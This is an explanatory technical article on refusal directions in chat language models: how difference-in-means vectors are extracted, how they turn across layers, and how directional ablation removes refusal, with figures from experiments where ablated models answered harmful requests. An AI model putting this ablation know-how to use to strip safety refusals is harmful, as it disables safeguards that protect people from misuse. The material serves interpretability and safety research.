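# How refusal directions change across the layers of a language model

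## What a refusal direction is and how it is tested

Most language models trained as chat assistants will refuse to explain how to break into a building but will describe the health benefits of yoga. A refusal direction is a vector in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply) that separates the requests it refuses from the requests it answers. To count as a refusal direction, the vector must also change whether the model refuses when it is added to the activations or removed from them.

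A large model can have eighty layers, and the activations at each layer yield a separate refusal direction. These directions might all point the same way, or they might change with depth until the last has little in common with the first. The best-known experiment on the subject does not settle which is true. Nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals outside researchers can inspect and alter. Many of these models are small or several years old.

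### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

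$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, and the researchers saw hints that some components delete information by adding its negative. A direction written early can therefore persist to the final layer, but it may not. The stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so it is meaningful to measure the angle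 between a vector from layer 5 and one from layer 25.

Chat models still only continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains. To produce a conversation, software wraps the user's request in a fixed template of markers. The tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply are called the post-instruction tokens. Llama-3, a family of open models from Meta, has five: one that closes the user's turn, three that together mark the start of the assistant's turn, and one for a pair of line breaks.

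Those tokens are identical whatever the user typed. Their embeddings therefore contain no information about the request, and anything that distinguishes a harmful prompt from a harmless one at these positions must have arrived through attention. They are a natural place to look for a refusal direction because they are the last positions the model processes before its first word, and a refusal usually shows in the first few words.

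### From two averages to a direction

The standard recipe is difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer $l$ and one token position $i$, and subtract the averages:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

where $H$ is the harmful set and $S$ the harmless set. The vector has a length, which measures how far apart the two averages lie. Dividing by that length leaves the unit direction $\hat{r} = r/\|r\|$. Two quantities then describe how strongly an activation $x$ expresses the direction. The projection $\hat{r}^\top x$ is the amount of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$. The cosine similarity, $\hat{r}^\top x / \|x\|$, is the same amount as a fraction of the activation's length, and runs from −1 to 1.

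Two interventions use the vector. Directional ablation deletes an activation's component along the direction, and activation addition shifts the activation by the whole difference vector:

$$\text{ablation: } x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x, \qquad \text{addition: } x' = x + r.$$

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of several thousand. At some layer, two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3). Two harmless prompts produce (2, −1) and (0, −1), with mean (1, −1). The difference between the means is $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful activation (5, 2) has projection 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 and cosine similarity 0.85, while the harmless (2, −1) has projection 0.4 and cosine similarity 0.18. Ablation turns (5, 2) into (5, 2) − 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, −1.68), leaving only the part at right angles to $\hat{r}$,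 whose projection is zero. Adding $r$ moves the harmless (2, −1) to (5, 3), which has a projection of 5.4, slightly above the harmful average of 4.8.

For interventions, a difference of averages tends to work better than a trained classifier, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the two methods on true and false statements in Llama-2 models. Their classification accuracy was similar, but shifting activations along the difference-in-means direction changed the models' verdicts more in seven of eight conditions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions computed from statements about cities, this shift moved false statements 77% of the way to being treated as true, compared with 13% for the classifier's direction.

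Nora Belrose, in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, gave a theoretical reason for using the difference-in-means vector. Experimenters do not know which linear readout of the activations a model uses. Belrose proved that, for the usual convex loss functions, any linear readout that predicts the labels better than a constant guess must have a positive inner product with this vector. Belrose also proved that this vector has the best worst-case effect of all directions. The proof covers only a linear readout of the edited activations, not what later, non-linear layers do with the edit.

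### The 2024 experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which shaped most later work. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors at every layer and post-instruction position, using 128 harmful prompts from public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used another 32 prompts of each kind for validation, and a selection procedure to choose one vector per model based on its effect on refusal and its side effects.

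The ablation test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of misuse. Two scores judged each reply. One flagged stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI"; the other came from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The second score was needed because a reply can apologise and then comply, or can avoid refusing without containing anything harmful. (Asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one of the altered models cheerfully explained that it is round.)

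Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests. Ablating the direction lowered refusal rates across the 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase dropped from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe dropped from 0.97 to 0.15. The reverse test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, which the models normally answer, and adding the vector caused refusals. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

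An intervention that badly damaged the model overall would also stop it refusing, so the result has to be checked for side effects. These were generally small. Llama-3 8B, for example, scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before ablation and 65.0 after. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, on which all 13 models scored lower after ablation. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. This is a reasonable explanation, but they did not test it.

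They concluded that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal, but they called the work an existence proof and acknowledged that the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead. Their experiments could hardly separate these possibilities, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same formulas to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but sorts its prompts by whether the model refused them, which is closer to the definition of a refusal direction.

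Later results also suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Researchers have also used the same ablation on models that write out a chain of thought before answering, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). But *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a chain of thought left in place partly resists a shift in the activations, and that a compliant chain of thought influences refusal even after the experimenters stop steering. In such models, some of the refusal signal is in the written text, outside any one residual-stream vector.

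### Extracted at one layer, removed at all of them

In their 2024 experiment, Arditi and colleagues extracted the vector at one layer and added it at that layer only, across all token positions. They ablated it at every layer and token position, after both the attention block and the MLP.

Researchers ablate a direction from the residual stream at every layer because a component removed at layer 12 can return at layer 13 if that layer computes it again from other information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for projecting a layer-40 direction out of all 80 layers of a model, though it studied the tendency of replies to derail rather than refusal. Derailed replies fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The effect of adding a direction can also fade. *Stories in Space*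 (2026), which also studied a topic other than refusal, found that the effect of steering at a single layer vanished within a few layers, while steering over a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

Intervening at one layer can be enough to suppress refusal. In a side experiment, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the vector only at the layer it was extracted from, and the refusal score of Llama-3 8B again fell to 0.01. However, this disturbed ordinary text more than ablation did. The model's loss on its own typical replies rose from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 under ablation. The toy example shows why, since ablation moves the harmful activation (5, 2) by 4.6 units but the harmless one (2, −1) by only 0.4, whereas subtraction moves both by 5. Subtraction therefore puts the harmless activation at (−1, −5), far from where harmless activations normally lie.

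Ablating one direction at every layer can remove refusal even if the refusal direction changes between layers, so the ablation result does not show that the same direction carries refusal throughout the network. Suppose that at the next layer of the toy model the harmful and harmless averages differ by (5, 0). The direction there is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with the original direction, (0.6, 0.8), is only 0.6. Removing the original direction at this second layer shrinks the gap between the averages from length 5 to length 4, so most of the separation remains. Refusal may still disappear, because the second layer may have computed its gap from the first layer's gap, which the ablation has already removed.

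Adding the direction at one layer gives even less information about other layers. It shows that the change causes refusal, but not how later layers represent that change.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post in which the team previewed the work, describes computing a difference-in-means vector for each layer and then selecting one by validation. Other experimenters keep the whole set. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for instance, ablates a separate direction at each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, so its method does not assume that the 62 vectors point the same way.

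### Readable, controlling, the same

Talk of "the refusal direction" of a model can run together three claims, which need different evidence:

- Refusal is readable at a layer: the activations there are enough to tell refused requests from answered ones.
- A direction at that layer controls refusal: changing activations along it changes what the model does.
- The direction is the same at every layer.

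Readability is the easiest of these to establish, but it does not guarantee control. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested both in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts. In layers 0 to 2, the refusal direction already separated the two groups with 65 to 88% accuracy, but steering along it had no effect or a slightly negative one. Subtracting the direction at layer 0 left the sample replies unchanged. In layers 8 to 15, the separation was high and steering worked. Perhaps the earliest layers represent little more than alarming vocabulary. The test used one very small model and 80 prompts, so the exact layer numbers should not be applied to larger models.

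The gap can be much wider for other concepts. Billa trained classifiers on five kinds of simple completion task in Gemma-2-2B and got above 93% accuracy at every layer. On one task, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.004 at the layer where the classifier did best and by 0.350 at the best layer for steering. A flexible classifier can nearly always find some boundary between two groups in a space of 2,304 dimensions, whether or not the model uses it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar gap in medical question answering, where steering did not correct failures that were decodable from the activations. Steering did flip replies for refusal, the positive control, but on only five of 50 borderline prompts.

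Being able to control refusal at many layers does not show that the refusal direction is the same at each one. Billa computed a separate vector at each layer and steered with it at that layer. Several of these vectors worked between layers 8 and 15, but they could all point the same way or turn steadily from one layer to the next. The 2024 experiment has the same limit because it showed control with only one vector per model and used that vector throughout.

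To test sameness, one has to compare the vectors themselves. The usual measure is the cross-layer cosine, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions extracted at two different layers $l$ and $m$:

$$\cos\left(r^{(l)}, r^{(m)}\right) = \frac{r^{(l)\top} r^{(m)}}{\|r^{(l)}\|\,\|r^{(m)}\|}.$$

Dividing by the lengths matters because activations grow as each layer adds to the residual stream, so a difference vector may be longer at a late layer only because of that growth. To compare lengths, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides each difference vector by the average size of the activations at its layer. Two random vectors in several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.6 between directions from different layers is far above chance and shows a real relation between the layers. But the square of 0.6 is 0.36, so 64% of one direction's squared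 length is still perpendicular to the other.

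## How far the direction turns from layer to layer

A refusal direction turns between two layers when the cross-layer cosine between its versions at those layers is below 1. In a model with 32 layers, and so 32 directions, comparing every pair gives a 32-by-32 table of cosines with ones along the diagonal, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. If the direction were the same at every layer, the whole heatmap would be bright. If it turned steadily, only a band along the diagonal would be bright, because each layer's direction would resemble those of its neighbours and few others. If it formed at some depth and then stayed fixed, the heatmap would show a bright square from that depth onwards.

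Two other measurements also produce a cosine at every layer and are easy to mistake for this one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports the cosine between a question's activations and the refusal direction at the same layer. That cosine could stay at 0.3 throughout the network even if the direction itself turned completely. The second measurement projects every layer's activations onto one fixed direction. If the projection shrinks with depth, the refusal signal may have weakened, or it may now lie along a different direction.

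The other measurement is the same-layer cosine, which compares directions from two different contrasts at one depth. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two vectors for attitude to risk in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers built both from the same activations but used a different measure of the model's choices for each. The correlation between the vectors was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. Because the correlation changed, at least one vector must have turned, but the figures do not show which one or how far. If both had turned together, the correlation would have stayed constant.

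### Each layer adds to the difference

The structure of the residual stream gives an exact formula for how the direction changes. At a given token position, write $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ for what the attention block and the MLP at layer $l$ add to the stream, so that $x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$. An equation that holds for every prompt also holds for averages over prompts. Average it over the harmful prompts, average it over the harmless ones, and subtract:

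$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta a^{(l)} + \Delta m^{(l)},$$

where $\Delta a^{(l)}$ is the mean attention output on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless prompts, and $\Delta m^{(l)}$ is the same for the MLP. So the next layer's difference-in-means vector is the current one plus the mean difference in what the two blocks write. Attention and MLPs are non-linear, but this does not matter here, because the formula concerns only the averages of their outputs. It does require the same prompts and the same token position at both layers. Anything a block writes equally for harmful and harmless prompts cancels out, so most of a layer's ordinary work leaves the direction alone.

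Call the combined write $w$, and split it into a part of size $\alpha$ along the current direction and a part of size $\beta$ perpendicular to it. Then

$$\cos\left(r^{(l)}, r^{(l+1)}\right) = \frac{\|r^{(l)}\| + \alpha}{\sqrt{(\|r^{(l)}\| + \alpha)^2 + \beta^2}}.$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the vector grows or shrinks without turning, unless $\alpha$ is negative and large enough to reverse it. If $\beta$ is large relative to the existing vector, the direction turns towards the newly added component.

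Suppose the difference vector at some layer has length 10 and the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2$, and the cosine between the old and new directions is 10/11.2 = 0.894, an angle of about 27 degrees. If every later layer also adds a vector half as long as the current one and perpendicular to the original vector and all earlier additions, each step multiplies the cosine with the original direction by 0.894. The cosine between neighbouring layers stays at 0.894, but the cosine with the original direction falls to 0.51 after six layers and 0.11 after 20, which is close to perpendicular.

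The original component has not gone anywhere. It still has length 10, inside a vector that has grown to length 93.

### Turning by addition and turning by cancellation

A direction can also turn because layers remove the old component while writing the new one. To turn a vector of length 10 by the same 27 degrees without lengthening it, a layer must write 4.5 units in the new direction and −1.1 units along the old one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of components that delete information in this way, so the possibility is a real one. If every layer did this, the cosines would be the same as in the first example, but the original component would fade:

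| Layers later | Cosine with the original | Original component left, by addition | Original component left, by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 10 | 1.1 |

A heatmap of cosines cannot distinguish these cases, because the cosine divides out the vectors' lengths. The undivided projection $\hat{r}^{(l)\top} r^{(m)}$ can distinguish them. It measures how much of the later difference vector lies along the earlier direction, so it stays at 10 if layers only add new components and falls if they cancel the early one. In the additive case, a late layer could in principle still read the early signal, but the signal would have less effect. Attention blocks and MLPs rescale the stream before they read it, so a component of fixed length shrinks relative to a stream that keeps growing.

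Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a comparison across layers means. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors from different depths on the grounds that an additive stream gives them a shared space. This is geometrically correct, but the coordinates may not keep their meaning from layer to layer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), researchers considered using cosine similarity to match features between layers, but dropped the measure after unpromising early results. (An SAE, or sparse autoencoder, splits activations into many candidate features.) They warned that the stream's internal organisation might shift over several layers, so that features with similar meanings would no longer have similar directions.

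*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites work that measured such shifts by splitting the change from each layer to the next into a rigid rotation of the whole residual stream and a remainder. Blocks only add to the stream, but their additions can imitate a rotation if they cancel the right parts of what is already there. If the whole stream rotates, most concepts' directions turn with it, so a low cosine between the refusal directions at different layers might not be specific to refusal. Comparing the refusal direction with directions for unrelated concepts in the same model could test this. The paper also cites a finding that models keep 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy when experimenters delete or swap adjacent layers, which suggests that a single step usually changes little.

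### The replication in three small models

One experimenter has published refusal heatmaps for three open models, as part of an attempt to replicate Arditi and colleagues' 2024 experiment. A DeepSeek model generated 1,000 pairs of harmful and safe requests, with the two requests in each pair as similar as possible except in intent. In one pair, the harmful request is about smuggling prohibited items through airport security, and the safe one is about how security staff detect them. The experimenter used the final token of these prompts to compute a vector at every layer. To test whether a layer's vector controls refusal, the experimenter removed it from the residual stream during generation. A language model then graded each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for compliance and for coherence.

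| Model | Pattern in the heatmap | Best single vector | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | Bright square in the middle-to-late layers | Layer 15 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Band along the diagonal | Layer 9 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bright square from about layer 15 | Layer 9 | 0.80 |

*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* describes the simplest of the three cases. Layers 1 to 10 showed little stable separation between harmful and safe prompts. A direction then formed and barely changed in later layers. The most effective vectors came from layers 14 to 16, inside or near the start of this stable range. Replies stayed coherent, with an average coherence score of 0.96 for the best vector.

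The results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, in *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, look quite different. Vectors from nearby layers were similar, but the cosine decayed quickly with distance. Separation was nevertheless strong. Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation, was 4.6 at layer 8 and rose to 6.8 at layer 15. The best vector for control came from layer 9, where the separation was smaller than at layer 15, and reached a mean compliance of only 0.21. The other layers in the results scored between 0.09 and 0.15. (The experimenter takes 0.21 to mean that the model still refused nearly 80% of the prompts, but since partial compliance earns 0.5, the share of outright refusals could be lower.)

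If refusal lies along a slightly different direction at each layer, removing several layers' vectors at once should remove more of it. So the experimenter then stacked the vectors from layers 7 to 10, computed perpendicular directions that span them, and removed all of these directions. Mean compliance rose to about 0.36. Adding layers 13 to 15 made little further difference, perhaps none beyond noise. A separate attempt with prompts about more extreme harms moved the best single-layer score only to 0.27.

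The experimenter concluded that refusal in this model occupies a low-dimensional subspace and that a further, less linear mechanism blocks the most severe requests. The first conclusion is plausible, since the stacked vectors did better than any one of them. However, removing four dimensions is a bigger intervention than removing one, and a fair comparison would remove the layer-9 vector plus three unrelated directions. The change in direction between layers may partly explain why single vectors did so badly in this model, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since removing several layers' directions together still gave only 0.36 and left most of the resistance in place.

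*Refusal Structure Across Models* reports that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors from layer 15 onwards were again nearly identical to one another, but they had less effect than the best vectors from earlier layers. Mean compliance was 0.10 with the layer-8 vector, 0.80 with layer 9, 0.34 with layer 10, 0.57 with layer 11 and 0.30 with layer 12. The experimenter thinks that early layers determine whether the model refuses and later layers carry the result forward, so high cosine similarity indicates that the direction is stable but is little evidence of where the decision happens. This fits the results, but the jumps between layers 8 and 12 are harder to explain. If adjacent vectors are similar, the fall from 0.80 to 0.34 between layers 9 and 10 means that either a small change in direction has a large effect or the vectors differ in something other than direction.

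The experimenter also suggested that a model has a bright square in the late layers of its heatmap when a single direction controls its refusals, but only three heatmaps support this. On the same page, peak compliance for four more models was 96% for Qwen3-1.7B, 90% for Gemma-2B, 39% for Phi-3-mini and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. Size alone cannot account for these differences, because Qwen3-1.7B was far easier to control than the larger Llama-3.2-3B.

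This is a small study by one person. Every model has fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Qwen-1.8B-Chat was already dated at the time. The test on the 1B Llama model used 100 prompts, so the standard error for a mean of 0.21 is up to 0.04. The rise to 0.36 is therefore probably real, but the gap between layer 9 (0.21) and layer 8 (0.15) may not be. The experimenter also describes the 1B heatmap inconsistently, first reporting a rapid decay across layers, then calling the cosines high and largely unchanged when repeating the extraction with extreme prompts.

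### How much of a low cosine is noise

Every refusal direction is an estimate from a limited set of prompts, and a different set would give a slightly different vector. Suppose two independent sets of prompts give directions with a cosine of $\rho_l$ at layer $l$ and $\rho_m$ at layer $m$. If the errors at the two layers are independent, the cosine one measures between the layers is roughly

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{\rho_l \, \rho_m}.$$

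When $\rho$ is 0.97 in both layers, a true cosine of 0.80 gives a measured cosine of 0.78, an error too small to matter. When $\rho$ is 0.75 in both, the measured cosine drops to 0.60, which makes the direction seem to have turned much further than it has.

Researchers nearly always use the same prompts to estimate the refusal direction at every layer, so the errors in the estimates are not independent. The residual stream carries the peculiarities of those prompts forward along with the refusal signal, which makes the directions at different layers look more alike than they are. Estimating the two directions being compared from separate halves of the data would remove the shared error.

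For most models the sampling error is small. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, researchers repeatedly resampled a set of 256 harmful and harmless prompts and compared the resulting refusal directions at each layer. The cosines stayed above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but were between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen3-8B after the researchers' own safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar check at layer 20 only, where directions from 100 very small random subsets had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the reference direction and a minimum of 0.90. So sampling error does not explain a cross-layer cosine of 0.3 between well-estimated layers, but it could explain a cosine of 0.75 in the early half of one of those safety-trained Qwen3 models.

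Resampling does not detect systematic effects of the extraction procedure. When software runs many prompts at once, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to equalise their lengths. The Qwen-1.8B experimenter computed every vector with and without this padding. The cosine similarity between the two versions was at least 0.95 in layers 1 to 6, fell to 0.69 at layer 8, and exceeded 0.99 from layer 16 to layer 22. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to padding in the layers just before the direction stabilises, which is also where the direction appears to turn most.

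High cosines can also be misleading. All activations at a layer share a large common component. Taking the difference of means removes it, but comparing the raw average activations of two layers does not, so those averages can look similar for reasons unrelated to refusal. Even after subtraction, if the harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic or vocabulary, the difference vector contains a topic component as well as the refusal signal, which may itself be mixed with a representation of harm. Suppose two layers have the same topic component, of length 8, and refusal components of length 6 that are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine between the layers' difference vectors is 64/100 = 0.64, all of it from the topic. Choosing harmful and harmless prompts that match closely in topic reduces this risk. Changing how those prompts are paired has no effect, because it does not change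 the difference between the two averages.

Averaging the vectors over layers before comparing them can also mislead, because the average may not resemble any layer's actual refusal direction. For example, the average of 16 mutually perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine of only 0.25 with each of them. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that averaging before rather than after comparing changed their results about eightfold. They compared steering vectors within each layer and then averaged the cosines, arguing that averaging first mixes nearly perpendicular vectors and destroys the relationship between them.

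Perpendicularity between layers is not quite enough to explain such a loss. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.5 at each of two layers, and neither vector at one layer overlaps with either vector at the other, their averages across the layers also have a cosine of 0.5. If the cosine is instead 0.5 at one layer and −0.5 at the other, the averages have a cosine of zero. Kocielnik and colleagues took absolute values within each layer, which would hide such changes of sign, so these changes may account for some of the gap.

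### What happens with other concepts

Kocielnik and colleagues also measured how fast their directions for risk-taking turned. They built the vectors with nine methods in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and injected them into a band of middle layers. The absolute cosine between a direction and its version two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers away it was close to the level of random vectors. These figures are consistent with a steady rate of turning, since halving the cosine every two layers leaves 0.06 after eight. In the worked example above, with a cosine of 0.894 per layer, it would still be 0.41 after eight layers.

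One of the nine methods produced a vector that turned less than the others, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. The researchers made this vector by averaging activations over the model's own responses, whereas most of the others came from the final token of the prompt. The models and the general topic were the same, so how far a direction turns depends partly on how it is extracted.

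A broader survey, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), also found that directions turn between layers. It tracked difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 base models, which have had no chat training. Henry divided each network into stretches of layers around the peaks in how well a concept separates, using an approach from the earlier *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026). The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a stretch averaged 0.285. When Henry split the prompts in half and compared the two resulting directions at a single layer, the cosine averaged 0.970 across seven models, so noise does not explain most of the turning. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the same check gave only 0.760.

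The largest turns between adjacent layers, one from each case, had an average cosine of about 0.62. If a layer produced that turn purely by addition, it would have to add a vector about 1.3 times as long as the existing difference vector. Even the directions Henry treats as settled had a mean cosine of 0.83 with the direction at the next layer, when there was a next layer to compare, which is a larger turn than in the worked example.

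Henry's 0.285 probably overstates the contrast with noise somewhat, because the split-half check used the layer where the concept separates best, while the comparison starts at a layer where the direction is fainter and harder to estimate. The result also depends on how finely the method divides the network, since the direction has fewer layers in which to turn over a shorter stretch. Henry, like Kocielnik and colleagues, used absolute values, so a complete reversal would count as no turning.

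Some directions turn more slowly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares steering vectors in Gemma-3 12B that were built from different planted cues and extracted at different depths. Three of them, from layers 12 to 41, had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. In a related comparison, a vector from layer 3 matched none of the others. These results differ too much from those for risk-taking for either to give a usable estimate for refusal. Together they do show that a concept's direction often turns substantially in ordinary transformers, so turning in a refusal heatmap isn't evidence that refusal is unusual.

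The largest change in angle is between two directions for truth. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave models true and false statements, with an instruction either to answer honestly or to lie. Under each instruction they computed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9, became perpendicular, and then moved towards pointing in opposite directions. Left and right showed a similar pattern in a task about seeing a table from another person's side.

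Yang and colleagues call this rotation, but they measure the cosine between the honest and lying directions at the same layer, not how far either direction turned from its own earlier version. The cosine also doesn't show that the model erased the original signal. Suppose both directions keep a shared component of length 10, and later layers add a perpendicular component of 40 when the model is honest and −40 when it lies. The cosine between the directions is then (100 − 1,600)/(100 + 1,600) = −0.88, although the early component is intact in both. An obvious candidate for the added component is the answer the model is about to give. An honest model answers "True" to a true statement and a lying model answers "False", so anything in the late layers that encodes the coming answer will have opposite signs in the two conditions.

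The statistical support varies between tasks. The team summarised each task by the largest drop in cosine from any early layer to any late layer, and tested it by shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times. For lying, the mean drop was 1.45 and was significant (p < 0.0001). Starting from a cosine near 1, that drop ends at about −0.45, so on average the two directions were far from exact opposites. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's mistake, the drop was 1.16, but shuffled labels produced similar drops (p = 0.63). Hallucination, the intended negative control, had a smaller drop of 0.88 that was significant. Picking the largest drop from many pairs of layers produces a sizeable number even from noise, so the raw drops can't be compared between tasks.

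Yang and colleagues also ran a causal test, which is more informative. They copied the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest runs, and both the answers and the geometry shifted towards lying. Copying randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The most influential heads were in layers 13 to 15. Yang and colleagues infer that lying and the divergence of the directions have a common cause, but they do not claim that one causes the other.

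For refusal, the factuality result shows only that an instruction can make two directions from the same statements diverge with depth. The reversal depends on the same true statement calling for opposite answers under the two instructions. The usual refusal contrast has no such switch, since the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones throughout. The factuality result therefore gives no reason to expect a refusal direction in later layers to point opposite to the one in earlier layers.

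## When one direction splits into several, or several merge

A chat model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, asks about a person who does not exist, or contains an alarming word despite being harmless. Researchers can find a separate refusal direction for each kind of refusal at every layer by contrasting those refusals with answered prompts. Two of these directions split if their cosine similarity, measured within each layer, falls with depth, and merge if it rises.

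Splitting and merging are changes across layers, so a measurement at one layer cannot show either. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 at layer 20. They are splitting if it was 0.9 at layer 10, and merging if it was 0.1. If it is 0.5 at every layer, the directions differ but are neither splitting nor merging.

When one direction splits into two, later layers may keep the component that the two share and only add a different component to each, as with the honest and lying directions for truth.

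### A changing mixture can look like a turn

The usual contrast between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones varies two things at once: the harmfulness of the request and the model's behaviour. Suppose a model represents harmfulness and refusal along two fixed, perpendicular axes. At an early layer, the difference vector has 1 unit of harmfulness and 0.2 of refusal, or (1, 0.2). At a late layer it is (0.5, 1.5). The early vector lies 11 degrees from the harmfulness axis and the late one 72 degrees, so the cross-layer cosine is

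$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{1.04}\,\sqrt{2.5}} \approx 0.50.$$

A heatmap would show a turn of about 60 degrees, although neither axis has moved. Only the proportions have changed.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, an experimenter also needs harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses. Taking the average for answered harmless prompts as zero, the four groups at the late layer would lie here:

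| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| Harmful | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) |

At the late layer, the difference between refused and answered prompts in the same row is (0, 1.5), which isolates refusal. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the same column is (0.5, 0), which isolates harmfulness. At the early layer, these differences are (0, 0.2) and (1, 0). They point the same way as their late versions, so the apparent turn disappears. The table also gives two estimates of each direction. If the refusal direction among harmful prompts differs from the one among harmless prompts, the two properties are not additive.

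Two of the four groups are hard to fill because well-trained models rarely answer clearly harmful prompts or refuse clearly harmless ones. The examples that exist are therefore unusual. A model may also answer a harmful prompt because it failed to detect the harm. Comparing such prompts with refused ones would again mix differences in detected harm with differences in behaviour.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

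Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four groups to study chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the post-instruction tokens. So they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

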